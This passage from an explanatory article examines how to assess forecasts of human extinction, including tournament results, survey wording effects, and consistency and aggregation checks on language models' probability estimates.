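Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts and perhaps slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but no more accurate than extending the trend. Neither simple method is useful for forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Assuming no change, for example, gives extinction a probability of zero every year, and that forecast would look accurate until extinction happened.

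The institute had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whose long-term views deserved more trust. It compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. The more accurate forecasters were not, as a group, more or less worried about extinction.

This result rules out a relationship strong enough to let us pick the right answer from the near-term scores, but skill could still matter. With 169 participants, a correlation smaller than about 0.15 would not be statistically significant, and 38 questions measure each person's skill only roughly.

 

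Giving the four AI questions more weight would favor the experts and their 3%, but these questions amount to little more than one observation because they all measured how fast the technology would improve. Speed was also not the main point in dispute. When a survey after the tournament asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was still only 1%. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

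### How wording changes the public's estimates

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, members of the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their answers in the form "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, according to the tournament report.

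The first of these is 750,000 times lower than 5%. Both the format and the examples had changed, so the surveys can't separate their effects. People who answer in percentages may rarely think of anything below 1%. The examples may also have anchored people's answers, since the new median was close to the odds of becoming president. Either way, most respondents probably had no settled estimate.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the two surveys tested only the public.

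Other surveys widen the range of estimates. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes earlier research in which Americans' most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, and the median was about 15%.

### Language models on the same question

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in a 2023 survey, the median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 0% and 70%.

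The models' agreement is weak evidence about the danger. Kauk thinks they were probably repeating published estimates, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Individual answers were also less stable than the overall median suggests. Only about 54% of their variance came from differences between models and their reasoning settings, and the rest came from asking the same model again at the same setting.

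More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical figure rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. But Kauk notes that price is an imperfect measure of capability, and among people in the tournament, better forecasters did not tend to see more danger. The question also has no deadline, and Kauk used a single English wording that asked for a number between 0 and 1. We don't know whether asking for a "1-in-X" answer would change the models' estimates as much as it changed the public's.

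Some new language models could make long-range tests possible. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several whose training text stops at a historical date, including TypewriterLM, which was trained only on English text written before 1913. Researchers could ask such a model for the chance of a world war within 30 years and score the answer today. These models are small, with 4 to 7 billion parameters. The people writing the questions also know what happened, which may bias their choice of events. The test would still cover decades instead of months, though it could not include human extinction.

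### Substitutes for an outcome

Researchers have several ways to judge a forecast without waiting for the event. The simplest is to check whether the forecaster used base rates carefully, and this should carry over well to dangers with a long record, such as natural pandemics. It helps much less with catastrophes caused by AI, because forecasters must first decide which past events are similar.

Another approach is to score forecasts of steps toward a catastrophe, such as AI capabilities or small nuclear exchanges. This works only if people who disagree about the catastrophe also disagree about the steps. In the tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, so those outcomes can't show which side is right. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI to find out why they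 disagreed.

Conditional forecasts can show more precisely where forecasters disagree. A forecaster might give a 40% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it arrives. The first forecast can be scored in 2040. The second can be scored only if AGI arrives, and even then it has all the problems of a single small probability described above.

The tournament also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The idea is that when nobody can observe the truth, the best way to predict what other careful people will conclude is to honestly try to find the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment on questions with known answers. People under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than people with no such incentive, and about as accurate as people paid for being right.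 A second study applied the method to an outcome that nobody could observe, so it could show how the method works in practice but could not measure its accuracy.

Tournament participants who best predicted others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of risk from every source. Lower estimates may be better, but the pattern could also arise because people who assume that others think as they do predict badly when their own views are unusual. Most estimates of extinction risk were close to zero, so the people with unusual views were mostly those with high estimates. Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict others' forecasts, would be even less informative for a language model, which could predict people's estimates well because it has read so many of them.

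Grilo (2024) found in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that 7 of 163 forecasters gave extinction from AI a probability of exactly 0. If the true chance were 0.38%, answering 0 instead of 0.38% would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.000014.

Consistency checks can test forecasts without knowing the outcome. If a system gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2030, and a 10% chance of a catastrophe if that happens, it should give a 2% chance of both happening. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten rules of this kind on models of the time, using questions whose outcomes were known. Models that broke the rule in this example more tended to forecast worse. Violations had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on questions from forecasting sites, and 0.71 on questions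 based on news articles.

Other rules were much less useful. Checking whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% gave a correlation of 0.60 on the first set of questions and −0.36 on the second. A system can also easily be consistent without knowledge, since answering 50% to everything passes several of the checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, they did not reliably become more accurate.

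The correlations come from questions that resolved within a few months, and they may not hold over longer periods. Paleka and colleagues therefore released 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can see whether the systems that were most consistent in 2024 were also the most accurate four years ahead.

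## How can a reader check a published AI forecast of catastrophe?

A reader can check how someone obtained a forecast of extinction and whether the model gives compatible answers to related questions, but can't compare the forecast with the outcome. Some of the checks below need only the published claim and take a few minutes, while the others need access to the same model and perhaps an hour. The full procedure is a proposal, as are the requirements for computing a probability, but researchers have tested most of the checks that involve questioning the model.

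### Reading the claim

A reader who sees a headline about an AI model's forecast, such as a 12% chance of human extinction, can check the forecast by looking for the answers to seven questions.

1. Which model produced the number, in which version and with which settings? "ChatGPT" could mean any of a dozen programs, with or without web search.
2. What was the full prompt? It includes any earlier conversation, any list of options and any figures the user mentioned.
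3. How many times did someone run the prompt, and did they report every answer?
4. What exactly is the event, and by what date?
5. Where did each input come from?
6. Did the program run code, and if so, where are the code, the data and the output?
7. Does this procedure, including any searching and averaging, have a track record on questions of this kind?

The event and the date matter most, because without them the number has no definite meaning and nobody can say what would prove it wrong. If the article uses the word "extinction" but the prompt used "catastrophic harm", the number is an estimate for catastrophic harm.

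The number of runs matters because people tend to post striking answers. If a chatbot answers 30% or more in one conversation out of ten, someone who asks 20 times has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% chance of getting at least one such answer. The user who posted Claude's "30-50%" on LessWrong gave readers more to check than most do, by naming the model, showing the conversation and mentioning that a new session produced no number.

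Questions 5 and 6 help a reader distinguish an estimate based on data from a formula with invented inputs, such as the hazard-rate answer that reached 10.6%. A claim without good answers to either can still deserve attention if the answer to question 7 is yes, as long as the record covers similar forecasts. Scores on elections and fuel prices are some evidence of a system's reliability in forecasting a nuclear test next year, but much weaker evidence of its reliability in forecasting human extinction by 2100.

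Published estimates often include a range, but a range is no substitute for a record of past accuracy. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to predict how far off a language model's forecasts would be. One used the model's stated confidence, and the other used a small separate program trained on thousands of resolved questions and on how much human forecasters had disagreed about them. The program's measure of uncertainty predicted the errors more reliably. Nobody could train such a program on extinctions, so a chatbot's "12%, with a range of 5% to 20%" is supported only by the model's stated confidence, the less reliable of the two.

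### Questioning the model again

For the remaining checks, the reader should use the model version and settings that produced the published forecast, turn off any memory of past chats, and start a new conversation for every question. A model with access to its earlier answer can make the next answer consistent with it. Asking each question about five times and averaging the answers also helps, since a single pair of answers can disagree by chance.

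The table applies the checks to the 12% claim. All the answers are invented, and each one below the first row is an average of five.

| Check | Rule | Invented answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat: "What is the chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2100?" | The same question and evidence should get the same probability | 10%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 15%; average 12% | Varies somewhat |
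| Reword: "How likely is it that AI wipes out the human race by the end of 2100?" | Questions with the same meaning have the same probability | 13% | Passes |
| Reverse: the chance that AI does *not* cause extinction by then | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 87% | Passes: 12 + 87 = 99 |
| Mention an irrelevant number, 2 in some conversations and 60 in others | An irrelevant number should change nothing | 9% with the 2, 19% with the 60 | Fails |
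| Shorten the time span to the end of 2050 | A shorter span can't have a higher probability than a longer one that contains it | 5% | Passes |
| Widen the event to extinction from any cause | A part can't be more probable than the whole | 15% | Passes |
| Split by whether superintelligence arrives by 2100 | The cases, weighted by their probabilities, add up to the total | 60% that it arrives; extinction 30% if it does, 1% if it doesn't | Fails: 18.4%, not 12% |

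The spread of the repeated answers shows how large a gap must be before chance is an unlikely explanation. Their standard deviation is about 2.7 points, so an average of five answers has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.7. A gap of less than about 3.5 points, roughly twice that last figure, could easily be chance. Rewording the question moved the answer by less than this, but the irrelevant numbers moved it by 10 points.

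If the prompt contained a figure, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20%, the reader can remove it and ask again. An expert's figure can be relevant, so a change in the answer isn't necessarily an error. But if the estimate falls to 3% without the figure, most of the original estimate came from the prompt.

In the last row, the calculation is 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.184. The difference between 12% and 18.4% shows that the model's answer depends on how the user breaks up the question, but it doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

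Comparing different time spans takes some arithmetic. If a risk is constant and its probability over *n* years is *P*, the probability in a single year is

annual probability = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance per century is 1 − 0.9^(1/100), or about 0.105% per year, and about 1.05% per decade. Dividing 10% by 100 gives nearly the same yearly figure, but this shortcut understates large risks. For a 90% chance per century, it gives 0.9% per year, when the correct figure is about 2.3%.

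In the invented example, if the risk is constant, 12% over the 74 years from the end of 2026 is about 0.17% per year, which gives 4% by the end of 2050. The model's 5% is close to that. But the risk may not be constant, so forecasts of 11% by 2050 and 12% by 2100 would also be consistent with each other. They would imply that people who survive to 2050 face a risk of only (0.12 − 0.11)/(1 − 0.11), or 1.1%, over the following fifty years. A reader could reasonably ask the chatbot why the risk should fall so steeply. If the explanation is poor, the two figures were probably separate guesses.

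### How often models fail

The usual argument for coherence is that someone who bets on incoherent forecasts can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, and will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if that party wins. Anyone can sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.20 and pay out at most $1, a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents. Paleka and colleagues measured incoherence by the size of this kind of profit. They counted a set of answers as a failure if it was at least as incoherent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%.

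By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the reversal check on 58% of questions from forecasting sites and 52% of questions based on news articles. It failed about as often on reworded questions. It failed less often on pairs in which the first event implies the second, and so can't be more probable than it. The failure rates there were 27% for questions from forecasting sites and 18% for those based on news articles.

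The profit measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, which suits forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose one model gives extinction 1% and survival 89%, while another gives 50% and 60%. Both totals are ten points away from 100%, but the guaranteed profit is nearly six times as large for the first model. The survival figures imply extinction probabilities of 11% and 40%, and the gap between 1% and 11% is more serious than the gap between 50% and 40%.

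Models' probability estimates can also err consistently in one direction. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as rainy and cold weather in England. For each pair, the models estimated the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other. Zhu and Griffiths then added and subtracted these estimates in combinations that should equal zero. The totals were close to zero when a combination had as many added terms as subtracted ones, but above zero when it had more added terms. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern in people.

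We would expect a model's estimates for separate disasters to add up to more than its estimate for any of them happening if every answer drifts toward 50%. Suppose a model's underlying probabilities for two kinds of disaster are 4% and 6%, and 10% for either. If each stated answer moves a tenth of the way toward 50%, the model gives 8.6%, 10.4% and 14%. The two separate estimates now add up to 19%, five points more than the combined estimate. Someone who asks a chatbot about ten separate ways for humanity to end and adds up the answers could get an alarming total, even if its answers reflect no new danger.

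Zhu and Griffiths also asked the models each question five times. Answers near 50% varied more than answers near 0% or 100%, so when a low estimate hardly changes between conversations, that consistency is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. The larger models were more coherent, but none was perfectly coherent.

Newer models do much better on simple checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on problems that contained all the evidence needed to work out the answer. When a model gave a separate probability for each possible state of a hidden factor, the probabilities typically added up to within 2 percentage points of 100%. The comparison with o1-mini isn't fair, because o1-mini had to forecast real events with much less evidence.

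Potash's experiment mainly tested whether the model's answers followed the splitting rule. In one problem, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model must judge from their records whether one of them is careful or careless. The correct probability that this source is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the source is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, then compared the model's direct answer for the overall chance with the total calculated from its other answers.

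The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, had the largest average gap, equivalent to the difference between 10% and 14%. Its gaps grew to about the difference between 10% and 20% on problems where several linked claims all had to be true and the prompt described the evidence in words such as "usually". Questions about catastrophes resemble these problems more than the simpler ones because they involve several steps and little numerical evidence. If a reader has time for only one check beyond repeating the question, the split is probably the one to try.

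Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from lasting incoherence. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the incoherence. Gemini's varied about as much, but around values other than zero, so averaging would leave some of it. More reasoning didn't improve coherence. The two most coherent models wrote 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote about 16,900 and came third.

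### Coherent answers can still be wrong

In Zhu and Griffiths's example, someone estimates that a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 40% chance of landing tails. These estimates are coherent, because they add up to 100%, but both are wrong. Likewise, one model could pass every check in the table with an estimate like Yampolskiy's 99.99%, and another could pass with 0.01%.

A reader learns more when a forecast fails a coherence check than when it passes. If two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth, but two close estimates could both still be far from it. In Potash's experiment, every model made larger errors on the problems where its answers disagreed more. The average error of a model's direct answers was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on problems where its answers were clearly incoherent as on those where they were coherent. A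 careful reasoner could work out the answers to those problems from the prompt, so coherence and accuracy both depended on using the evidence well, whereas a model can give coherent estimates of the probability of extinction without having any evidence.

Making the answers coherent doesn't reliably correct them. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth overall, but a particular answer may get worse. Suppose a model gives extinction a 10% probability and survival 80%. Adding 5 points to each makes them coherent, because 15% and 85% sum to 100%. If humanity survives, the sum of the two squared errors falls from 0.05 to 0.045, but the squared error for extinction rises from 0.01 to 0.0225. This may partly explain why Paleka and colleagues' adjustments didn't reliably make forecasts more accurate.

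Splitting a question into parts doesn't reliably improve the answer. The total implied by a model's parts was closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39% to 49% of Potash's cases, depending on the model. A reader who finds a gap between the two should therefore report both figures, 12% and 18.4% in the invented example, rather than choosing the one that looks more carefully derived.

### When many models agree

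Asking several models and averaging their answers is a useful check on one model's answer only if the models make different mistakes. The same is true of other systems that combine forecasts.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 models on 254 questions from Manifold Markets, a prediction site where people bet play money. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which their makers have since replaced, and none could search the web. For 94 of the questions, the outcome came after every model's training text ended. On these, the average of the 15 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, where lower is better. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the average and every individual model.

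Douven got better results with formulas that used 160 other questions to learn how to weight the models. The best scored 0.241, only slightly better than 0.25, and with 94 questions the difference could be luck. That formula gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and its weights had almost no relation to how accurate each model was alone. Nine of the 15 models got negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

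Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, reached a similar conclusion using questions from Metaculus's contest for AI forecasters. Many leading models made highly correlated predictions, so extra forecasts from the same or similar models added little. The best combinations used accurate models that made different errors. Grok 4 was especially useful because its predictions were less like those of the other leading models.

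Shared training text is a likely cause of the correlation. Companies train their models on much of the same public web, and many models were trained on the same surveys and essays about AI risk. Douven measured the correlation between errors but not the overlap in training text, and similar training methods could also contribute. Choosing good weights requires questions with known outcomes. Nobody has those for extinction, so nobody can learn which models' estimates to trust or subtract.

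### Four polls of AI models

Opper's polls are good material for practice because Opper publishes the models' names, the wording of the question and nearly every answer. The polls do better than most published claims on the first three questions on the list, though each model seems to have answered only once per round.

In the largest poll, Opper asked 50 models for the probability of "catastrophic/existential/suffering risks" from advanced AI, and told them not to repeat other people's estimates. It published 49 replies under the heading that the models estimate a 10% to 20% chance of doom. The heading fairly summarizes the central estimates, since 40 of them are in that range, including 13 at exactly 15%. The other nine run from 5% to 35%. A reader could easily mistake 10% to 20% for the margin of error, but the models' own ranges reached as low as 1% and as high as 65%.

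The question didn't specify a time period, so the models' estimates covered different ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 18% for roughly the next 50 years, and MiMo V2.5 gave 20% for the period up to 2150. If the risk is constant from year to year, these similar totals imply annual risks of about 0.40% for Gemini and 0.18% for MiMo. At that annual rate, Gemini's estimate for the period up to 2150 would be 39%.

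Many replies relied on published opinion despite the instruction. GPT-5 and Trinity Large Thinking both cited a survey of AI safety leaders with a median of 25%, and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10%. Trinity's reply presents its own estimate of 35% as one that "bridges the gap" between these two figures, although it is higher than both. Gemma 4 31B, from Google, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, gave the same estimate and range in identical sentences. Nine of the 49 replies came from OpenAI's models. The poll therefore contains far fewer than 49 independent opinions.

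A reader can also find problems within a single reply. OpenAI's o3 multiplied three probabilities to get 6%, then reported 8% to allow for "unknown unknowns". Perplexity Sonar's headline gave a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, but further down it gave about 15% for a catastrophe short of extinction, which is only part of that event and so can't be more likely. It later mentioned 20% for a broader definition, so the reader has to guess which event the headline figure refers to.

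Opper's *Total human annihilation in next 100 years* asked six models about extinction from any cause and let them choose only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Four chose 25%, which became the result, but that figure reflects the limited options more than the models' views. Grok 4.1 Fast chose it while citing Ord's figure of about 17% and surveys with medians of 5% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 also cited the 17% and acknowledged that 25% was higher than most experts' estimates. The closest option is 25% for any estimate between 12.5% and 37.5%, and 0% for anything lower. The surveys' 5% to 10% would therefore round to 0%, which several replies rejected because it sounds like a claim that extinction is impossible. Ord's 17% was also for existential catastrophe, which includes disasters that leave survivors.

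In Opper's *Chance AI ends humanity*, six models debated before giving their final answers, from options that included 3%, 10% and 25%. Kimi K2.5 moved from 25% to 10%, citing other models' points that isolated groups of people would survive most disasters and that expert surveys have medians of 5% to 10%. The point about survivors is a good reason to lower an estimate of extinction if the 25% had really been for catastrophe in general. The surveys were more published opinion, passed on by other models. Five models voted for 10%, but these aren't five separate estimates, because the models had read one another's arguments.

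The summary of the debate also wrongly states that all the models agreed on 10%, when GLM 5 kept its answer of 25%. Readers who see only such a summary can look for the individual replies and check it against them.

A fourth poll, Opper's *What is your p(doom)*, asked about extinction or permanent human disempowerment caused by superintelligent AI. Three of five models chose the range from 26% to 50%. Four models took part in all four polls, so readers can compare their answers, though Opper lists slightly different versions of three of these models.

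| Event in the question | Time span | How models answered | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, existential or suffering risks from advanced AI | None given | Any number | 15% | 18% | 15% | 15% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment by superintelligent AI | None given | Choice of eight ranges | 26–50% | 1–10% | 1–10% | 26–50% |
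| AI ends humanity | None given | Choice of eight numbers, after debate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction from any cause | 100 years | Choice of five numbers | 25% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

The rows describe different events, so a reader shouldn't average them or treat their differences as disagreement. But extinction and permanent disempowerment are both part of the broad event in the first row, so the second row should never be higher than the first. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 each gave 15% for the first row and at least 26% for the second. These look like real inconsistencies, though the answers to one question may cover a longer period than the answers to the other, and with only one answer per question, a reader can't tell whether the gaps would persist.

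Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers look worse but may be coherent. It gave a 10% chance that AI ends humanity and a 0% chance of extinction from any cause. But the first question had no deadline, while the second covered only 100 years. The second question was also multiple choice, and no option was closer to 10% than 0% was. A reader could find out which explanation is right by asking the model both questions again with the same deadline and no answer options.

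Most of the models in these polls now have newer versions, so the percentages are an outdated record of what chatbots write, but the problems with menus, missing dates and shared sources don't depend on the version.

### What each outcome permits

After these checks, a reader can put a published number to one of four uses.

An estimate is best discarded if nobody can work out which event it refers to, if someone chose it from many unreported runs, or if the form of the question largely determined it. Examples include Opper's 25% for human annihilation and any estimate that changes severalfold when the user mentions an irrelevant number. Discarding a high estimate doesn't show that the danger is small.

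A number that mostly repeats what people have written is a summary of published opinion. The 10% to 20% from Opper's large poll and the 10% that followed the debate are both examples. Such a summary can be a quick way to learn what people who write about AI risk tend to say, but it isn't independent of the surveys behind it. Those surveys are better sources because they report how many people answered, who they were, and what they were asked.

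An estimate with no relevant track record counts as one judgment if it concerns a definite event with a date, comes with the full prompt and all the answers, and passes most of the checks. The reader can give it about as much weight as a well-read stranger's opinion and concentrate on the reasons. Five runs of the same model still count as one judgment, and several models from the same company count as little more than one. The 12% in the invented example could qualify, but only as a range of 9% to 19%, because the answers varied that much when the wording changed.

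A reader can treat a number as a forecast if it refers to a clear event with a deadline and comes from a fixed procedure with published scores on many similar questions. Several AI forecasting systems now meet this standard for questions about the next few months, which can include warning signs such as a nuclear test or an AI system passing a capability threshold. A reader can record one of these forecasts with its date and score it later. No system has scores on questions like human extinction by 2100, so even the best system's answer to that question is a single, untested judgment.
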